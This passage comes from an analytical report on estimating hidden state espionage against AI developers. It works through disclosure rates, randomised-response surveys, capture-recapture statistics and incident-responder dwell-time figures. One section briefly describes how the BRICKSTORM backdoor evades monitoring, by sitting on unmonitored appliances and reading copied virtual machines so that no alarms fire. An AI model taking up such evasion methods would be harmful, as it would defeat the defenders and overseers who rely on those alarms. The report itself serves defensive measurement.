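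Companies also have money at stake. Tom's Hardware reports that after the Mercor breach, several groups of plaintiffs sued the company, and Meta paused its contracts with it. An AI developer seeking investors or government contracts has similar reasons to avoid attention. OpenAI's executives, however, seem to have kept the 2023 breach private because they thought it did not harm any outsider enough to need announcing.

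Several of these pressures are stronger when the intruder is a state, because government requests and classified tips are more likely. But when police arrest an insider, the case becomes public through the courts even if the employer would prefer to keep it secret. Hackers working from abroad can usually avoid arrest. The public record may therefore overstate the share of detected cases that involve employees rather than remote break-ins.

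A developer that stays silent may have had no breach, may have had one it never noticed, or may be lawfully keeping one secret. An explicit denial should be slightly stronger evidence that no breach occurred. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and falsely denying a theft of weights might violate that ban. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that never found its intruder could deny the theft without breaking the law.

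### A range for the disclosure probability

Nobody appears to have published a ratio of detected to disclosed intrusions for AI developers. The state summaries are unlikely to supply one, because their definitions are so narrow that the total could be zero no matter how many thefts went undisclosed. CIRCIA could help if CISA published counts by sector, which researchers could compare with public announcements.

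The closest available measurements are of ransomware reporting. Of the large Dutch companies that suffered a ransomware attack, 48 per cent told the police. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said in January 2023 that only about 20 per cent of the victims of the ransomware gang Hive had reported to law enforcement. FBI agents had infiltrated the gang's network, so this figure did not depend on victims answering a survey honestly. The disclosure probability for espionage is likely to be lower than these figures, because victims who tell the police may not tell the public, and because ransomware stops people working, which makes it harder to hide than a copied file.

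Listed companies may also be more likely to withhold the worst incidents. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks companies had disclosed with attacks they had withheld but other people later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6 per cent in the month when a withheld attack came to light, against 0.7 per cent for a disclosed one. Some of the difference may reflect investors' anger at the concealment. The study also predates Item 1.05, and it could not include attacks that are still secret.

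Any estimate of the probability of disclosure should specify a time period, because secrets leak gradually. If a concealed breach had a constant 4 per cent chance of leaking each month, the chance that it had become public would be 39 per cent after one year and 62 per cent after two. The OpenAI breach would have counted as undisclosed in a study that tracked each breach for only a year.

A reasonable working estimate is that a state penetration known to an AI developer has a 5 to 50 per cent chance of becoming public within two years. This range is a judgement. Measurement supports only the upper end, and only indirectly, through the Dutch figure of 48 per cent. AI developers attract more reporters than most companies and have staff who talk to them, which is a reason not to set the upper end much lower. The lower end is based only on RAND's interviewees, who said that most such attacks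 stay secret, and that would fit 10 per cent or 1 per cent equally well. If three penetrations had become public, the range would imply that the victims knew of between 6 and 60, not counting any they had missed.

The true value's place in the range depends on which of the four claims is being estimated. The probability is likely highest for any access, because that claim includes old cases, which have had the most time to leak. It is probably near the bottom of the range for current access, because investigators have the strongest reason for secrecy while the intruder is still inside. Developers can easily treat a loss of insights as minor, as OpenAI did. A theft of current weights would be harder to keep secret, because many people in the company and in government would soon have to know. However, it would also give the government its strongest reason to ask for silence.

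## Asking people indirectly about concealed incidents

The range of 5 to 50 per cent for the disclosure probability is wide because nobody has counted the intrusions that companies know about and keep secret. Employees could tell researchers about them, but answering a direct question might break a promise to their employer, and perhaps the law. Survey researchers have developed techniques that let people answer such questions without revealing, even to the interviewer, whether they know of a concealed intrusion.

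### Warner's randomised response

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed the original technique. Applied to concealed breaches, it would work as follows:

1. The researcher writes two opposite statements: "I know of an intrusion that my employer has kept secret" and "I know of no such intrusion".
2. The respondent spins a pointer where the interviewer cannot see it. It selects the first statement with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p.
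3. The respondent says "yes" if the selected statement is true and "no" if it is false, without saying which statement it was.

A "yes" may come from someone who knows of a concealed intrusion and drew the first statement, or from someone who knows of none and drew the second. With p = 0.7, a person who knows of one is 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.3 times as likely to answer "yes" as a person who doesn't. If 2.5 per cent of staff know of a concealed intrusion, a "yes" raises the probability that the respondent is one of them to only 5.6 per cent.

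The answers are still informative about the whole group, because the researcher knows p. Let π be the share of people who know of a concealed intrusion and λ the share who answer "yes". Those who know say "yes" with probability p, and the others with probability 1 − p, so:

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

Solving for π gives the estimator:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Suppose 500 people take part with p = 0.7, and 31 per cent say "yes". If nobody had a secret, 30 per cent would still say "yes", so only the extra percentage point is informative. The estimated share of people with a secret is (0.31 − 0.30) ÷ 0.4 = 0.025, or 2.5 per cent.

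The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, is √(λ(1 − λ)/n) ÷ (2p − 1) for n respondents. Here it is about 5 percentage points, twice the estimate, so the result is compatible with anything from zero to about 13 per cent. Reducing the error to half a percentage point would take about 53,000 respondents. A direct question would need fewer than 1,000 if everyone answered truthfully.

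Warner accepted the extra noise because people do not always answer direct questions truthfully. A larger sample reduces the noise from the spinner but not the error from lies. For rare secrets, however, the sample must be very large before his method is worthwhile. If the true share is 2.5 per cent and half of those with a secret deny it when asked directly, the direct estimate will be 1.25 percentage points too low. Warner's method would need about 8,500 respondents to reduce its standard error to that size.

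Setting p closer to 1 reduces the noise but makes each answer more revealing. At p = 1 the method is a direct question, and at p = 0.5 the answers contain no information.

### Three variants

In the unrelated-question variant, chance decides whether the respondent answers the sensitive question or a harmless one with a known rate of "yes" answers. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, had respondents think of an acquaintance's house number. If it began with a digit from 1 to 5, as about 78 per cent do, they answered the sensitive question. Otherwise they answered a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in the first half of the year. In the example above, this design would cut the standard error from about 5 points to 2. The gain comes entirely from weaker protection, since a person with a secret would now be eight times as likely to answer "yes" as a person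 without one.

The crosswise model replaces Warner's spinner with a harmless question, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February. The respondent says only whether his answers to the harmless question and the sensitive one are the same or different. The estimate uses Warner's formula, with λ as the share answering "the same" and p as the known frequency of "yes" to the harmless question. Neither answer looks safer, whereas a nervous respondent using Warner's method may say "no" whatever the spinner shows. The crosswise model's weakness is that careless answers pull the estimate towards 50 per cent. If nobody has the secret and a tenth of respondents answer at random, the estimate will be 5 per cent.

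A list experiment, also called the item count technique, divides respondents at random into two groups. One group receives a short list of harmless statements, and the other receives the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.80 and 1.85, the sensitive statement is true of an estimated 5 per cent of respondents. The harmless statements add a lot of noise. With 250 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points. The method also fails to protect anyone in the second group for whom every statement is true, because their total reveals that the sensitive one is true of them.

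### Do people answer more truthfully?

The best test of randomised response is to question people whose true answer the researcher already knows. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, found six such studies, all of people known to have done the thing in question. On average, 38 per cent of answers were false with randomised response, against 49 per cent with other methods. The results varied, and in two of the five studies that included ordinary face-to-face interviews, the interviews produced fewer false answers than randomised response.

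The same meta-analysis covers 32 studies in which the truth was unknown. These studies relied on the "more is better" assumption, that the method which finds more of an embarrassing behaviour is more accurate. By that standard, randomised response did better on 168 of 226 questions, and its advantage was larger for more sensitive topics. If these results were reliable, they would be encouraging for a question about concealed espionage.

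Later studies gave good reasons to doubt the assumption, at least for the crosswise model. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, asked members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection, both of which are true of almost nobody in Germany. Direct questioning gave estimates of practically zero for both, but the crosswise model gave 8 and 5 per cent. These were false positives, cases in which the method attributes something to people who never did or had it. Because false positives raise the estimate, a method that produces them will seem to get more honest answers than direct questioning even when it does not.

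Höglinger and Jann measured both kinds of error by giving 6,505 online workers a chance to cheat. In one game, players privately predicted the roll of a die and won $2 if they reported a correct prediction. Only one in six should have won by luck, and the excess of reported wins showed that about 25 per cent had cheated. The researchers then used different techniques to ask the players whether they had been honest. When asked directly, 10 per cent of the cheats admitted cheating. The unrelated-question variant raised this to 15 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance, and the crosswise model raised it to almost 30 per cent. But the crosswise model also counted about 11 per cent of the honest players as cheats. Its overall estimate of just over 15 per cent was closest to the true rate, but about half of that estimate came from people who had not cheated.

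Wolter and Diekmann (2021), in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, repeated the test for rare illnesses and organ transplants in surveys of 2,607 German students and 3,203 Swiss panel members. The crosswise model again produced false positives, of 5 to 15 per cent. Haste was part of the cause in the Swiss survey, where 58 per cent of the crosswise group spent less than half a minute on the instructions. Another cause was that the frequencies of answers to the harmless questions differed slightly from those expected. When the researchers used the measured frequencies instead, the students' false positives were no longer distinguishable from zero, but the Swiss ones remained.

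The list experiment did better, with a significant false positive in only one of six tests, but it is not clearly reliable. Wolter and Diekmann cite a survey by Riambau and Ostwald in which a list experiment implausibly implied that 12 per cent of respondents had been invited to dinner by Singapore's prime minister.

Some researchers still defend the crosswise model. In *Nothing but the truth?*, Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021) told some of their 1,946 student participants to fake answers that would make them look good. This badly distorted the direct estimates but did not affect the crosswise ones. This is fair evidence that people find crosswise answers hard to manipulate, but an estimate inflated by careless clicking would stay inflated under the same instructions. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas) found that, across 141 questions,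 crosswise estimates were on average 4.9 points above direct ones. For a rare behaviour, random answers from a tenth of respondents would be enough to produce a gap of that size.

Any survey of this kind should therefore include a question to which the true answer is almost always "no", as Höglinger and Diekmann recommend. If an estimated 6 per cent of security staff have dealt with an incident that the researchers invented, an estimate that 7 per cent know of a concealed intrusion means very little.

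### A survey of security staff

Höglinger and Diekmann note that researchers have used the crosswise model to ask about corruption and the drug trade, and *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* adds plagiarism and tax evasion. No published survey appears to have used any of these techniques to ask security staff about concealed breaches.

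Suppose five AI developers each employ 100 security staff, and a university persuades all 500 to answer a survey that uses Warner's method with p = 0.7. These numbers are invented, but the real ones are unlikely to be large enough to change the result. Asking everyone removes the sampling error, but the noise from the spinner still gives a standard error of 5.1 percentage points, or about 26 people. If a team of 20 knew of a single concealed intrusion, the survey could not distinguish this from no concealed intrusion. If all 100 security staff at one company knew of it, they would make up 20 per cent of respondents, nearly four standard errors above zero, and the survey would probably detect it.

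The survey would thus mainly detect secrets that many people share, which are also the most likely to leak. It could still be useful before they do. OpenAI told its staff about its 2023 breach more than a year before the press reported it, and a survey that summer might well have shown that one of the five companies was concealing something. It would not have shown when the incident happened, what it involved or whether a state was responsible, because researchers cannot follow up individual answers. The method also protects respondents but not their employer, so a company with something to hide would have a strong reason to refuse access.

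A positive result would also be hard to convert into a number of intrusions. If 50 people know of a concealed incident, there may be one incident known to all of them or ten known to five each. Asking one well-informed person per company avoids this problem but leaves only five respondents, so the researchers would have to survey many more companies.

Suppose researchers asked the security chiefs of 5,000 technology companies and found that 10 per cent had concealed an intrusion, while another 2 per cent had publicly disclosed one. The disclosure probability would be about 2 ÷ 12, or 17 per cent, with a range of roughly 13 to 23 per cent because of noise in the survey. This would improve on the range of 5 to 50 per cent, provided that AI developers behave like other technology companies. But the estimate covers intrusions of every kind. If only 1 per cent of the companies had concealed a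 penetration by a state, the standard error of 1.6 points would be larger than the share being measured.

Like ordinary victim surveys, these methods can only reveal incidents that respondents know about, even if they conceal them. A convincing positive result could still support the claim that a state has gained some access, if the question specified a state and the respondents had good grounds for the attribution. The methods would probably miss even a known case of current access or theft of current weights, because the company would restrict knowledge of it to a few people while it investigated.

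### A survey of researchers

The other design would ask researchers whether anyone they suspected of working for a foreign government had sought non-public information from them. Researchers may hide such approaches for fear of losing access to projects or coming under suspicion themselves. The numbers are more favourable for this design. With 5,000 researchers, p = 0.7 and a true share of 10 per cent, the standard error would be about 1.7 points.

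The company could compare the survey's estimate with its own records. If about 500 researchers had noticed an approach and only 100 had told the security department, about four in five had not reported it. The survey would miss any approach that the target did not recognise, such as questions from a supposed investor or a friendly academic at a conference, and it would count some innocent conversations that seemed suspicious. A high figure would make it more likely that a state is trying to collect algorithmic insights systematically, but it would not show how much the state obtains, because an approach is only an attempt.

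Asking the same researchers whether they had ever passed secrets to a foreign service would be close to useless. Spies are presumably rare, and a spy gains nothing by answering truthfully, however well the method protects him. If there were five spies among the 5,000, the true share would be 0.1 per cent and the standard error about 1.6 percentage points. A false positive rate of 5 per cent, at the low end of what Wolter and Diekmann found for the crosswise model, would falsely add about 250 spies to the estimate.

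## Capture-recapture: estimating missing intrusions from overlapping lists

In capture-recapture, also called multiple systems estimation, researchers compare two or more existing lists of cases and use the overlap to estimate how many cases appear on none of them. Unlike a survey, the method needs no respondents. Ormosi borrowed it from biologists to count cartels. Epidemiologists use it for diseases and drug use, and software engineers have tried it on undiscovered design flaws, according to a column for the computing association USENIX.

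### The two-list estimator

Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. A week later she catches 80 fish, and 20 of them have tags. If the second catch is typical of the lake, a quarter of all its fish have tags, so the lake holds about 400.

Lists of crimes work in the same way. Let n1 be the number of cases on one list, n2 the number on another, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, m/n2, is an estimate of the first list's coverage, which is the share of all cases it contains, n1/N. Setting the two equal gives:

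m / n2 = n1 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m

The US National Academies, which reviewed the method as a way of counting people who cross the border illegally, call this the Petersen estimator. The smaller the overlap between the lists, the larger the share of cases missing from them.

For a public list of intrusions, coverage is the detection probability multiplied by the disclosure probability. A single count of public cases cannot supply that product, but a second list could, if four assumptions held:

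- Closed population: no case joins or leaves between the two lists. Attacks in a past year meet this condition fairly well. Computers that an intruder controls at the moment do not, because he gains some and loses others.
- Correct matching: researchers can tell when two entries describe the same case. If they miss a match, m is too small and the estimate too high.
- Independent lists: being on one list does not change a case's chance of being on the other. If one list feeds the other, m is too large and the estimate too low.
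- Equal chance of capture: every case is equally likely to get onto a given list.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French hospital study that used the method, adds the condition that every entry must be a real case. This condition would be hard to meet for a list of penetrations, because attribution to a state is often uncertain.

The estimate can be wrong even when neither list is copied from the other, if some intrusions are easier to detect than others. Suppose there are 100 clumsy intrusions and 100 skilled ones, and two lists each independently include half of the clumsy ones and 5 per cent of the skilled ones. Each list will have about 55 cases, with about 25 on both, so the formula gives 55 × 55 ÷ 25, or about 120, when the true number is 200. The estimate is too low because both lists include a larger share of the easy cases, which makes them overlap too much. It would be right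 if just one list were a random sample of all the intrusions, even if the other still included mostly clumsy ones.

### Three lists and an untestable assumption

A third list lets researchers relax the assumption that the lists are independent. A case can appear on three lists in eight combinations, from all of them to none, and researchers can count the cases in every combination except the last. They usually fit a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of the expected count in each combination as a sum of terms. The model has one term for the overall level, one for the size of each list, and an interaction term for each pair of lists, which measures how much more or less often cases appear on both than they would by chance. A final interaction term covers all three lists together.

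That makes eight unknown terms and only seven counts, so researchers have to assume something about one of the terms. By convention they set the three-way interaction to zero. This means that the association between any two lists is the same among cases on the third list as among cases missing from it. The number of missing cases is then:

missing cases = (product of the three counts for one list only × count for all three lists) ÷ product of the three counts for exactly two lists

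Nobody can test this assumption, because it involves cases that appear on none of the lists. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) point out in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that two models can fit the observed counts equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. They argue that researchers who cannot justify an assumption from what they know about the lists should not publish an estimate.

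Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, show how much can depend on this choice. They used lists from drug treatment, probation and arrests for possession, which together contained 192,551 different people in England with problem use of opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10. Four models that fitted the counts perfectly gave totals of 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. The conventional assumption leads to 927,000, a figure that experts considered infeasible and that was more than three times the previously published estimate.

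Referral is the likely cause. Courts put some of the people arrested on probation, and the criminal justice system sends drug users for treatment. Jones and colleagues call such people "precaptured", because their first appearance on a list led to their second, so the second can't be used to estimate how many others are missing. They simulated two populations of 200,000 in which some people were referred from one list to another. The conventional model estimated 174,000 for one population and 307,000 for the other. A model that included the actual pattern of referrals estimated 199,800 for the second population. The researchers would have had no reason to choose that model without outside knowledge of the referrals.

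### Ransomware attacks on Dutch companies

Tom Meurs and his co-authors applied the method to computer crime in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, using three lists of attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. The lists came from police reports, the leading Dutch incident-response company, and leak sites, where attackers name victims who have not paid. The researchers matched entries by company name, company size and time of attack, and found 477 different attacks.

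| Where the attack appeared | Large companies (over 250 staff) | Medium (51–250) | Small (up to 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police only | 30 | 48 | 293 |
| Responder only | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Leak sites only | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Police and responder | 8 | 13 | 4 |
| Police and leak sites | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Responder and leak sites | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 57 | 88 | 332 |

For large companies, the police list has 48 attacks, the responder's list 11 and the leak sites 19. The two-list formula gives a different total for each pair:

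| Lists compared | Calculation | Estimated attacks on large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Police and responder | 48 × 11 ÷ 10 | 53 |
| Responder and leak sites | 11 × 19 ÷ 3 | 70 |
| Police and leak sites | 48 × 19 ÷ 10 | 91 |
| Three-list model, as published | | 138 |

The estimate of 53 is impossible, because the lists already contain 57 attacks. The police knew of ten of the eleven large companies on the responder's list, which suggests that the two lists are not independent. The responder may encourage clients to go to the police, or both lists may over-represent the most serious attacks. The estimate of 70 depends on only three shared cases. With two it would be 105, and with four it would be 52.

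The published three-list estimates are 138 attacks on large companies and 219 on medium ones, but both appear to count the observed attacks twice. One model in the study's comparison table treats the police list as independent of the other two lists combined. The police list has 48 large companies, the other lists together have 27, and 18 appear in both, so that model's total is 48 × 27 ÷ 18 = 72. The table also gives 72, so its figures must include the observed attacks. For the model the researchers preferred, the table gives 81. Elsewhere the study labels this number (80.7 before rounding) as the unobserved attacks and adds the 57 observed ones to reach 138. The figure for medium companies has the same problem. The preferred model's totals would therefore be 81 and 131, which means the lists missed 24 attacks on large companies and 43 on medium ones.

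According to the published abstract, only 41.4 per cent of attacks on large companies were reported to the police. But that figure is the share of attacks that appeared on at least one of the three lists (57 of 138). The police list alone contains 48 attacks, which is 35 per cent of 138 or 59 per cent of 81.

The preferred model allows for a link between the police and responder lists but not a direct one between the police and the leak sites. The researchers chose it because it scored best on a standard measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity. Two other models scored almost as well, giving totals for large companies of 72 and 169. The conventional three-list formula does even worse when applied to each size of company separately. It implies that the lists missed no attacks on large companies, because none appeared on the responder's list alone. For medium companies it requires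 dividing by zero, and for small ones it gives about 33,000 missing attacks.

The researchers reject their own estimate of 2,373 for small companies (95 per cent interval 1,273 to 7,057). Only ten of the 303 small-company attacks on the police list appear on either of the other two lists. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* describes the same problem in public health, where too little overlap between lists makes estimates unstable. Many small companies cannot afford a responder, and attackers may not bother to name them, so they could often appear only on the police list.

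Meurs and his co-authors were reassured that the Dutch business survey's attack rates for large companies in 2021 and 2022 fall within their range of 2.1 to 4.7 per cent. However, that range appears to cover all four years together, while the survey's rates are annual. Year for year, the survey's rate is more than twice the published estimate and about four times the corrected one. Even with 57 large-company cases of a crime that victims cannot miss, plausible models give estimates that differ by a factor of more than two.

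### The lists available for espionage

State intrusions appear in four kinds of public list: security companies' reports on hacking groups, government warnings, indictments, and victims' disclosures. Someone could match the cases on any two lists and apply the formula.

These lists are not independent of one another. A security company may pass its findings to a government, which then warns the public about the same operation. A company may disclose a breach because the FBI told it about the intrusion. Prosecutors rely on evidence from victims. The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview would appear on both a list of press reports and a list of victims' disclosures, but Anthropic's statement was a response to Bloomberg's story.

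Copying between two lists makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 intrusions, and a security company and a government each independently discover 20. About four will be on both lists, and the formula correctly gives 20 × 20 ÷ 4 = 100. If the company also tells the government about half of its other 16 cases, the government's list grows to 28 and the overlap to 12, and the formula gives 20 × 28 ÷ 12, or about 47. Both organisations are also more likely to notice careless intruders than careful ones, which lowers the estimate further.

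Some practices instead reduce the overlap between lists. A government may ask a security company not to publish a case during an investigation, and companies may specialise in different regions or hacking groups. Indictments tend to involve employees, while security companies mostly report on remote hackers. If two lists covered entirely different kinds of operation, they would share no cases and the formula would give no finite answer. Many reports also withhold the victim's name, so a researcher who reads about "a US technology company" in one report and a named firm in another may miss the match and count a single intrusion twice.

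With two public lists, copying and the shared preference for easy cases probably outweigh the other sources of error, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. It is still not a safe minimum, because a few missed matches in a small overlap can double it. With three lists, simulations by Jones and colleagues show that even the direction of the error is hard to predict.

Their remedy is to record where each case came from and when it reached each list, and then to remove the entries that one list passed to another. Public reports on espionage seldom give enough detail for this, but the organisations that compile the lists could do it with their own files. In the Netherlands, the National Cyber Security Centre exchanged data on ransomware incidents every month in 2025 with the police, prosecutors and cybersecurity companies, according to its annual review, *Ransomware Jaarbeeld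 2025*. A similar exchange for espionage would help match cases across lists. It could also create new referrals, so participants would have to keep the cases they found themselves separate from those they learned of through the exchange.

### Intrusions that no list could catch

Capture-recapture cannot estimate the number of intrusions that had no chance of appearing on any list, even if the lists are independent. The method in effect counts each listed case as itself plus some unlisted ones. A listed case that had a 50 per cent chance of being found represents two cases, itself and one that everyone missed, while one that had a 1 per cent chance represents 100. Cases with no chance of being found are never listed, so no listed case represents them.

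The problem also arises when an intrusion's chance of being listed is low but not zero. If ten intrusions each have a 10 per cent chance of appearing on at least one list, there is a 65 per cent probability that at least one of them will, which would give researchers some evidence that such cases exist. If each has a 1 per cent chance, that probability falls below 10 per cent, and the lists will most likely look the same as if the ten intrusions had never happened.

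Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) show in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* that very different assumptions about the hard-to-find cases can fit the same lists equally well but imply very different totals. If hard-to-find cases are common enough, the expected squared error of a standard estimate of the total is infinite. This happens even when chances of capture are spread evenly between zero and one. Johndrow and colleagues therefore propose estimating only the observable population, meaning the cases whose chance of appearing on at least one list is above a chosen threshold.

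For espionage, an estimate of 40 intrusions would cover only the kind that security companies, governments or victims sometimes find. It would leave out any OC5 operations that evade all of them, and there could be none of these or dozens. Adding another list helps only if it can record cases that the existing lists always miss. The attacker's own files could be such a list. The Cipher Brief's article used a rough version of capture-recapture when it compared Soviet records with the cases that victims knew about.

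### Botnets

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of state intrusions. The nearest work concerns botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals control through malicious software. Weaver (2010) studied one called Conficker in *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation*. In January 2009, published estimates of its size ranged from 9 million to 15 million computers.

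Other researchers had already used simple capture-recapture on botnets, but Weaver explains why its assumptions often fail. Computers join a botnet when they become infected and leave when their owners clean them, so the population is not closed. Observers see internet addresses rather than computers. A hundred infected computers in an office may share one address, while a home computer may get a new address every day. More active computers are also easier to see.

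Weaver proposed working from the software's behaviour instead. Computers infected with Conficker-C searched for one another by contacting random internet addresses, so someone who monitors a known share of all addresses can calculate the chance of noticing an infected computer. In a laboratory test by other researchers, an infected computer settled at about 200 contacts every five minutes, or 2,400 an hour. If these were all random, an observer who monitored 0.15 per cent of addresses would receive an average of 3.6 contacts an hour and have a 97 per cent chance of receiving at least one in a given hour.

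This is a direct calculation of a detection probability, which estimates of espionage lack. It was possible because Conficker probed many random addresses and analysts had reverse-engineered its code. An intruder who contacts only his own server sends nothing to a monitor that watches for such probes.

### Five developers and very few cases

The number of known intrusions at AI developers is too small for ordinary capture-recapture. Suppose a security company and a government agency each know of three penetrations at five leading developers. The estimate of the total is 4.5 if two cases are on both lists and 9 if one is, and there is no finite estimate if none is. Statisticians often use Chapman's adjusted formula, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives about 4, 7 and 15. It avoids dividing by zero, but the answer still depends on one or two cases.

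Researchers could get more cases by including several hundred technology companies, but the lists might cover AI developers better or worse than the other companies. States may use their most skilled operators against the leading developers, which would lower coverage of them, but those developers probably also search harder for intruders.

A random search avoids the problem of dependent lists. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called an anchor stream. The researchers wanted to know how many breast cancer patients in an Atlanta registry had suffered a recurrence. Existing reports covered only some of the recurrences, so they drew a random sample of 200 patients and had specialists review their medical records. Because the sample was random, it was independent of the existing reports.

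AI developers could apply this design to their computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers have a joint register of 2,000 important machines, and that ordinary alarms have correctly identified 12 as compromised. Investigators then choose 200 at random, a tenth of the register, and examine them thoroughly. They find three compromised machines that no alarm had flagged. The estimated total is:

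12 + 3 ÷ 0.1 = 42 compromised machines

The standard error is about 16. Investigators can also use the sample to correct for false alarms. If half of the 12 flagged machines in the sample turned out to be clean, they would count only 6, and the estimate would fall to 36.

Like random searches by threat hunters, this would provide evidence about current access, but would miss intruders whom the investigators cannot recognise and insights lost through conversation. The number of compromised machines can also exceed the number of intrusions, because one intruder may control many machines.

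If investigators found nothing on the 200 machines, up to 28 of the 2,000 could still plausibly be compromised. If only one were compromised, the investigators would have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A spy may need only one machine to copy a model's weights, so the developers would do better to examine every machine that can reach the weights and use random sampling for the rest.

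## Dwell time: what it says about intruders who were never found

No AI developer appears to have published the results of a random search for intruders. Incident responders, the security firms that companies call in after a break-in, publish figures on how long the intruders they found had been inside. People often cite these dwell times in arguments about hidden intruders, but the figures cover only intruders who were detected.

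A responder measures the dwell time of a case as follows:

1. Something reveals the intrusion, such as an alarm, a warning from the police or a ransom note. This fixes the end date.
2. Investigators search logs, files and memory for the intruder's traces. The oldest trace fixes the start date.
3. The dwell time is the number of days between the two.

Dwell time is therefore counted from the first surviving evidence, which may be later than the actual break-in. ITWeb's report on an earlier set of figures gave the same definition, the days from "first evidence of compromise" to detection.

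### Mandiant's figures for 2025

The best-known series of dwell-time figures comes from Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google. The latest edition, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

| Cases in 2025 | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All cases | Median 14 days |
| Victim found the intrusion (52% of cases) | Median 9 days |
| An outsider told the victim (34%) | Median 26 days |
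| The attacker told the victim (14%) | Median 7 days |
| Ransomware | Median 9 days |
| Espionage | Median 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers hired under false identities | Median 122 days |
| Intrusions using BRICKSTORM | Mean 393 days |

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder control a machine from outside. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that since March 2025 Mandiant has responded to intrusions involving it at American law firms, online software providers and other companies. The intruders, whom Mandiant suspects of links to China, install it on network appliances that cannot run the monitoring software used on ordinary computers. They then copy the virtual machines that store passwords and read the copies without switching them on, which does not trigger the alarms on the originals. In some cases they also search the mailboxes of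 developers and system administrators. Google's analysts, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said these methods generate "minimal to no security telemetry", or little to no data for defenders to examine.

The BRICKSTORM figure is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise a great deal. If intruders were detected at a constant rate, a mean of 393 days would correspond to a median of about 272 days, a little over twice the espionage median.

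The 52 per cent figure is the share of detected intrusions that victims found without being told. It is not the probability of detection, which would also have to count the intrusions that everyone missed. Victims' and outsiders' discoveries also cannot serve as two lists for capture-recapture. Once one party has found an intruder, the other usually has nothing left to discover, so the lists would barely overlap whatever the true total.

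### Why the median fell from 416 days to 14

Mandiant's median for all cases has fallen by more than 95 per cent since 2011.

| Year | Median (days) | Year | Median (days) | Year | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 2016 | 99 | 2021 | 21 |
| 2012 | 243 | 2017 | 101 | 2022 | 16 |
| 2013 | 229 | 2018 | 78 | 2023 | 10 |
| 2014 | 205 | 2019 | 56 | 2024 | 11 |
| 2015 | 146 | 2020 | 24 | 2025 | 14 |

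Defenders have probably become better at finding intruders. The share of victims who found the intrusion themselves rose from 6 per cent in 2011 to 53 per cent by 2016, but was no higher in 2025, at 52 per cent.

The mix of cases has changed as well. Ransomware gangs announce themselves, so a rise in ransomware shortens the median even if nobody gets better at detection. Suppose the median stays at 5 days for ransomware cases and 60 days for all others, and within each group the chance of detection is the same each day, however long the intruder has been there. If ransomware grows from a tenth of cases to half, the overall median falls from 51 days to 14.

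Mandiant attributed the large fall in median dwell time in 2020 partly to better detection and partly to a surge in ransomware and extortion, according to CISO MAG. The median fell again in 2023, when ransomware rose from 18 to 23 per cent of cases (SiliconANGLE, 2024). By 2025 ransomware was down to 13 per cent of cases and the median had risen to 14 days. Mandiant attributes the rise in the median largely to long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups it encountered that year, up from the 8 per cent Mandiant (2025) reported for 2024.

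Ransomware cannot explain the whole decline in dwell time, because 59 per cent of the other cases in 2025 were also discovered within 30 days. But the espionage median of 122 days is longer than the 2016 median for all cases. The overall median therefore greatly understates how long companies take to find spies.

The yearly figures also cover periods of different lengths. The 2021 median, for example, covers the fifteen months beginning in October 2020 (Mandiant, 2022).

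Another responder, Trustwave, reported a median dwell time of 80.5 days for 2015 and 49 days for 2016, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Median Dwell Time for Hackers Drops to 49 Days*. Mandiant's medians also fell between those years but were about twice as long, perhaps because the two firms had different clients and handled different kinds of attack.

### Do companies catch intruders within two weeks?

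The median dwell time in Mandiant's cases was 14 days, so half lasted longer. About 38 per cent lasted more than a month, and nearly 12 per cent more than six months. These figures exclude intruders who were never found, because they have no recorded dwell time, so the median does not show that companies generally catch intruders within two weeks.

We can learn little from the median dwell time about intruders who were never found, as a simple model shows. Suppose that each day an intruder is inside, he has a small constant chance h of being detected and a small constant chance c of leaving undetected.

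1. The probability that he is still inside and undetected after t days is e^(−(h + c)t).
2. Detections therefore occur around day t at a rate of h × e^(−(h + c)t).
3. Adding these up over all days gives the share of intruders whom someone eventually detects, h / (h + c).
4. Dividing the rate in step 2 by this share gives the distribution of dwell times among detected cases, (h + c) × e^(−(h + c)t). It depends only on the sum of h and c.
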